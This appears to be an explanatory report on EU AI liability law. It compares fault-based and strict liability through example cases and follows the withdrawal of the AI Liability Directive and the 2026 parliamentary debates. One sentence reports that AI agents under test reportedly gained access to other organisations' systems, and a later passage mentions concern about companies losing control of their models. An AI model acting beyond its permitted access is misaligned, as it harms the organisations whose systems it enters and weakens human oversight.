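Under national fault law, the patient might never learn about the scanner. If she did, she would still need an expert to show that the older scanner's images caused the program to miss the tumour. The 2022 proposal would have let her ask a court for the program's records. If she proved that the hospital had ignored the instructions, the court could have presumed that this caused the mistake. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the program also missed the tumour on images from a modern scanner. She would still have had to prove that earlier treatment would have spared her the €80,000.

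The proposal would not have helped her if a doctor had relied on the program's advice and sent her home. But doctors can trust a program too readily. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using it.

The product rules give her a claim against the provider, but the provider can reply that the program failed only because the hospital misused it. Even with the right scanner, one missed tumour would not prove a defect, since no program finds every tumour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle to decide what counts as a defect in complex systems that change over time.

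Under strict liability, the scanner would not matter, and the hospital would owe the patient €80,000 once she proved that the missed tumour had caused her loss. If nobody had made a mistake and the program was as safe as people could expect, strict liability would be the only one of the four regimes likely to compensate her.

The applicant has a harder case. Any of these rules that covers her loss requires her to show that she would have got the job. If she had a one-in-four chance, some national courts might award her a quarter of her loss, or €7,500, while others would award nothing. National law may also exclude compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The 2022 proposal would not have changed that, and a court might have doubted whether the employer's duty to monitor the program was meant to protect applicants from lost pay.

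Strict liability would help the applicant only if lawmakers included this kind of loss. Bertolini's framework would address "physical or virtual harm", according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers her loss. Strict liability would therefore do much more for the patient than for the applicant, even though supporters of new rules often used hiring and discrimination as examples.

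### Objections to strict liability

One objection to Bertolini's rule is that it would decide who is strictly liable by using the AI Act's high-risk list, which lawmakers wrote to determine which companies must test, document and supervise their systems. The list includes threats to fundamental rights as well as physical dangers. Strict liability has traditionally covered physical dangers to bystanders, and Voss's 2020 draft list was limited to these. The AI Act covers diagnostic and recruitment software but leaves the safety of cars largely to separate legislation. Hacker had proposed adding autonomous vehicles.

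Under strict liability, the hospital using the diagnostic program would pay for every harmful miss, including tumours that a competent doctor would also have missed. If a doctor read the scans instead, the hospital would pay only for negligence, so it could save money by going back to doctors even if the program made fewer mistakes. This could happen often, since the European Commission expected products and services with AI to be safer than traditional ones in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022). Lawmakers could limit liability to mistakes that a competent doctor would have avoided, but the patient would then again have to prove something close to fault.

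Bertolini's consistency argument for the list is partly persuasive, because companies already need to know whether their systems are on it. But Zenner told Simmons & Simmons that companies struggle to work out whether the Act treats their product as high-risk. Under strict liability, that uncertainty would also affect who pays for an injury.

The list could help close the loophole for human approval that Belgium had criticised in the 2022 proposal. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes draft Commission guidelines from 2026 that keep a system in the high-risk category if the person checking its output cannot in practice overturn it. If strict liability followed the same approach, a token reviewer would not protect the company from liability.

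Another concern is that strict liability would raise insurance costs. Suppose the scanning program reads 100,000 scans a year and its misses cost 20 patients €80,000 each, for a total loss of €1.6 million, or €16 a scan. If only five patients can prove fault, insurers pay €400,000, or €4 a scan, and the other 15 patients bear the remaining €1.2 million. Strict liability would quadruple the insured cost in this example without changing the total harm. It would move the 15 patients' losses to the hospital, which could spread them over all its scans.

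Strict liability could also make premiums easier to calculate, because insurers would not have to predict how courts in 27 countries would judge fault. Zenner made a similar argument for liability rules in general, writing that they would create "predictable, priceable risk". But predictable rules would not make up for the lack of claims data, which Parliament had conceded in 2020.

Zenner also cited a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU's internal market already have insurance. Those policies reflect existing law, so the figure does not show how much strict liability would cost. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, questioned the need for even the Commission's milder proposal because the product liability rules were similar and covered more software.

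Strict liability could hurt or help small firms, depending on how the law treats contracts. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a study of the product liability reform by the think tank ECIPE, found that legal uncertainty significantly affects the value industries create, especially in software and other digital sectors. Opponents of strict liability can argue that a new ground for lawsuits adds to companies' legal risk, while supporters can reply that a single EU rule would make that risk easier to predict. The study did not examine strict liability for AI, so it does not settle which effect would be larger.

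Under Bertolini's rule, the firm that uses a system could be the first to pay, even if it is small. If a two-doctor clinic used the scanning program, it would owe the patient €80,000 and have to recover part of that from the provider. Under Zenner's assumption of equal shares, it could recover €40,000, but it would get nothing if its contract with the provider waived that right. Bertolini's rule would therefore need something like Zenner's ban on unfair terms to protect small firms. Joint and several liability would let the patient sue the provider directly, but Bertolini considered it insufficient when several companies are involved and the cause is uncertain. But under his own rule, if the clinic had no insurance and could not pay, the patient would have a valid claim but no compensation.

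## Formal withdrawal, the declined court challenge and renewed calls, October 2025 to December 2026

On 6 October 2025, the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal that Voss wanted to rewrite, through notice C/2025/5423 in the EU's Official Journal. The strict-liability plans of 2025 therefore never reached a vote. Bird & Bird had expected the withdrawal within six months of the February announcement, but it took almost eight. Parliament could have kept working on the text until then, but afterwards it could only accept the withdrawal or ask the EU Court of Justice to annul it.

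### The law on withdrawing proposals

The EU treaties give the Commission the right to propose most laws and let it alter a proposal until the Council has acted. They do not expressly mention withdrawal, but in *Council v Commission* (C-409/13), the Court of Justice held in April 2015 that these rules also allow the Commission to withdraw a proposal.

That case concerned financial assistance to countries outside the EU. The Commission had proposed a regulation that would let it approve each aid package itself. Parliament and the Council agreed instead that every package should go through the full legislative procedure, and the Commission withdrew the proposal before they could adopt it. The Council sued and lost. The judges accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if a planned amendment would distort it so badly that it could no longer achieve its purpose.

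They also set limits. The Commission cannot use withdrawal as a veto over legislation it dislikes. It must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if either sues, back those reasons with convincing evidence or arguments. It must also cooperate sincerely with both. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, the Commission promised to consult them before a withdrawal and to respond to their views.

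The Commission met the condition on timing, since the Council had not acted on the AI Liability Directive. It had given a reason, "no foreseeable agreement", and could have supported it with the governments' sceptical replies of October 2024 and IMCO's opinion. But the 2015 judgment did not settle whether poor prospects alone are a sufficient reason. Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on the directive, let alone an amendment that distorted it. Parliament could therefore have argued that the Commission had given up before negotiations began.

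Parliament had two months to bring an action for annulment. Under the Court's procedural rules, that period begins 14 days after an act appears in the Official Journal and is extended by ten days for distance, so the last day to sue was 30 December 2025.

A successful court challenge would have revived the 2022 text, including the fault-based design that Voss wanted to replace. He could then have tried to amend it, but the Council would still have had to approve any changes.

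### JURI's vote against suing

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* that JURI was due to decide in early December whether to challenge the withdrawal. He compared the plan to a legal action over the proposal on standard-essential patents, which the Commission had put on the same withdrawal list. Parliament had a stronger complaint about the patent proposal's withdrawal, because it had already adopted a position on that proposal in February 2024.

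The committee rejected the challenge on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reports that an "overwhelming majority" declined to sue and that the centre-right was solidly opposed to suing. Who proposed the action, the exact vote count and the members' reasons remain unconfirmed.

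Voss had called the withdrawal a strategic mistake, but he could still have thought a lawsuit would fail or achieve too little. For the same reason, the result does not show how many JURI members opposed the directive itself.

### What people harmed by AI can rely on

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that, without the directive, fault-based claims generally depend on national law. National law can sometimes deal with AI quite easily. In June 2026, for example, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

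The ruling supports the argument by Svenja Hahn and other opponents of the directive that existing law can handle new technology. However, it is little guide to the cases that worried the directive's supporters, such as that of a rejected job applicant who may not know that software made the decision. The summaries in this case were public, and it was clear which company had published them.

The revised Product Liability Directive adds no-fault claims against manufacturers from 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text moved the start date for products one day earlier, so the rules include products that reach the market on 9 December itself.

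Many governments were late in writing the directive into national law. In August 2026 the law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, bringing the total to at least four, and other countries may also have finished during the autumn.

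In January 2026, the Bundesrat, the upper house representing Germany's states, adopted comments on the government's product liability bill, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) describes the law as Germany's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. It takes effect on 9 December, but courts will still have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

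Austria was further behind, with no government bill in parliament by 4 December, although consultation on its draft law had ended on 12 November, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Januschewsky, who was about to release an app, argued that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software. The reform also removes the €500 that claimants had to bear themselves when their property was damaged.

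The delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments but does not itself impose duties on private companies. If a defective AI product reaches the Austrian market on 10 December and injures someone before the new law is in place, the victim cannot enforce the directive directly against the manufacturer. An Austrian court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can. If that is not enough, the victim may be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline, but that would mean a second legal dispute.

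Even the countries that meet the deadline will not have identical rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), found that nine countries were keeping the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Finland's draft leaves it out. If such a defect caused self-driving wheelchairs to injure users in Germany and Finland, the manufacturer could escape liability in Germany but would have to pay in Finland.

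Access to evidence will differ too. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft limits orders to evidence that already exists and rules out fines for companies that refuse. But Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions that apply when proof is excessively difficult. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

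These differences have arisen under a directive that generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. The withdrawn proposal set only minimum rules, so it would probably have left larger differences. This supports Virkkunen's preference for regulations.

### The debate of October 2026

Liability returned to Parliament's agenda in 2026 after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reportedly gained access to other organisations' systems. Members of Parliament called for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission, E-10-2026-003743. Soares (2026) mentions the question in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* but does not name its signatories.

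On 22 October the full Parliament debated global rules for AI, and much of the argument was about the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. Stanciuc reported that she told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump.

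Van Sparrentak argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should face the same standard. The revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply seven weeks later, would hold them to that standard for many injuries to consumers.

The point she raised about testing is part of a wider gap in the product rules, which cover only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. A developer could argue that a model still under test is neither. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could not use these rules to recover its losses either, and would have to sue under national law. The 2022 proposal would have covered its claim, but perhaps without court-ordered disclosure, because a general-purpose model under test might not have counted as high-risk.

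Not all technology companies opposed new liability rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. It would be much narrower than the directive and wouldn't help a patient or a job applicant.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's EPP group, opposed more regulation. She said that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" when they demanded it, and that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. She added that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape global rules.

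Kokalari had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI omnibus, which trimmed the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The postponement weakens her argument for now, because a claimant cannot base a case on the breach of a duty that does not yet apply. Even once the duties are in force, fines can punish a company without helping the person it harmed, as Benifei said in an interview that Soares cites.

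Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward" and had not expected Parliament and the Council to agree soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised product rules already covered certain aspects of liability.

The governments' 2024 replies support what Síkela said about the Council. But Parliament and the Council had not tried to reach an agreement, because neither had settled its own position. Síkela also left out the Commission's wish to simplify EU law, which Virkkunen had stressed in 2025.

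### Voss and his group in 2026

Unlike Kokalari, Voss proposed in the debate an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors nuclear programmes. Soares reported that it would include mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, incident notification and liability requirements.

Soares does not report whether Voss wanted these requirements to be strict or who would have to pay. One possible model is nuclear law. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, must carry insurance or other financial security, and can usually limit its liability to a fixed sum. Voss's 2020 plan for AI had the same main elements. However, the nuclear conventions cover a small number of known sites, and companies can copy an AI system and run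 it almost anywhere.

An international regime would also need the agreement of governments outside the EU, including the United States and China, and would probably take much longer than an EU law. An inspectorate would not by itself give an injured person a claim.

Voss was also dissatisfied with how the Commission was enforcing the AI Act, according to a second-hand account in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that Voss thought enforcement was not at the level it should be and that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. Uuk also named Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak among the members who believed that the recent incidents had exposed gaps in the law.

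The Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them only since 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first requests about three weeks later, so by October it had had little time to impose penalties. At a summit in Dublin that month, Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

Voss therefore disagreed with Kokalari and Virkkunen, both from his political family, about whether the existing rules were enough. On liability he was closer to Benifei and van Sparrentak. But unlike Agius Saliba, he is not reported to have called for the directive's return in the October debate, where he proposed international rules.

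The international part of his idea had wide support. On 12 November Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It called for an international agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members were voting on a long text mainly about other matters, so the vote does not measure support for new liability rules.

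Two days earlier, compensation had come up in the liberal Renew group, whose member Svenja Hahn had welcomed the withdrawal. At a seminar on children and AI chatbots, the Irish member Michael McNamara said that parents may be able to see what a chatbot told their child but can hardly find out how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress. In its account of the seminar, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), Renew Europe noted that the Commission had promised to assess whether a new liability proposal was needed. The group wanted that assessment to consider how easily families can obtain redress.

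The revised product rules may help some of these families, because once a family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose how it designed and tested its product. But the family would still need to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm.
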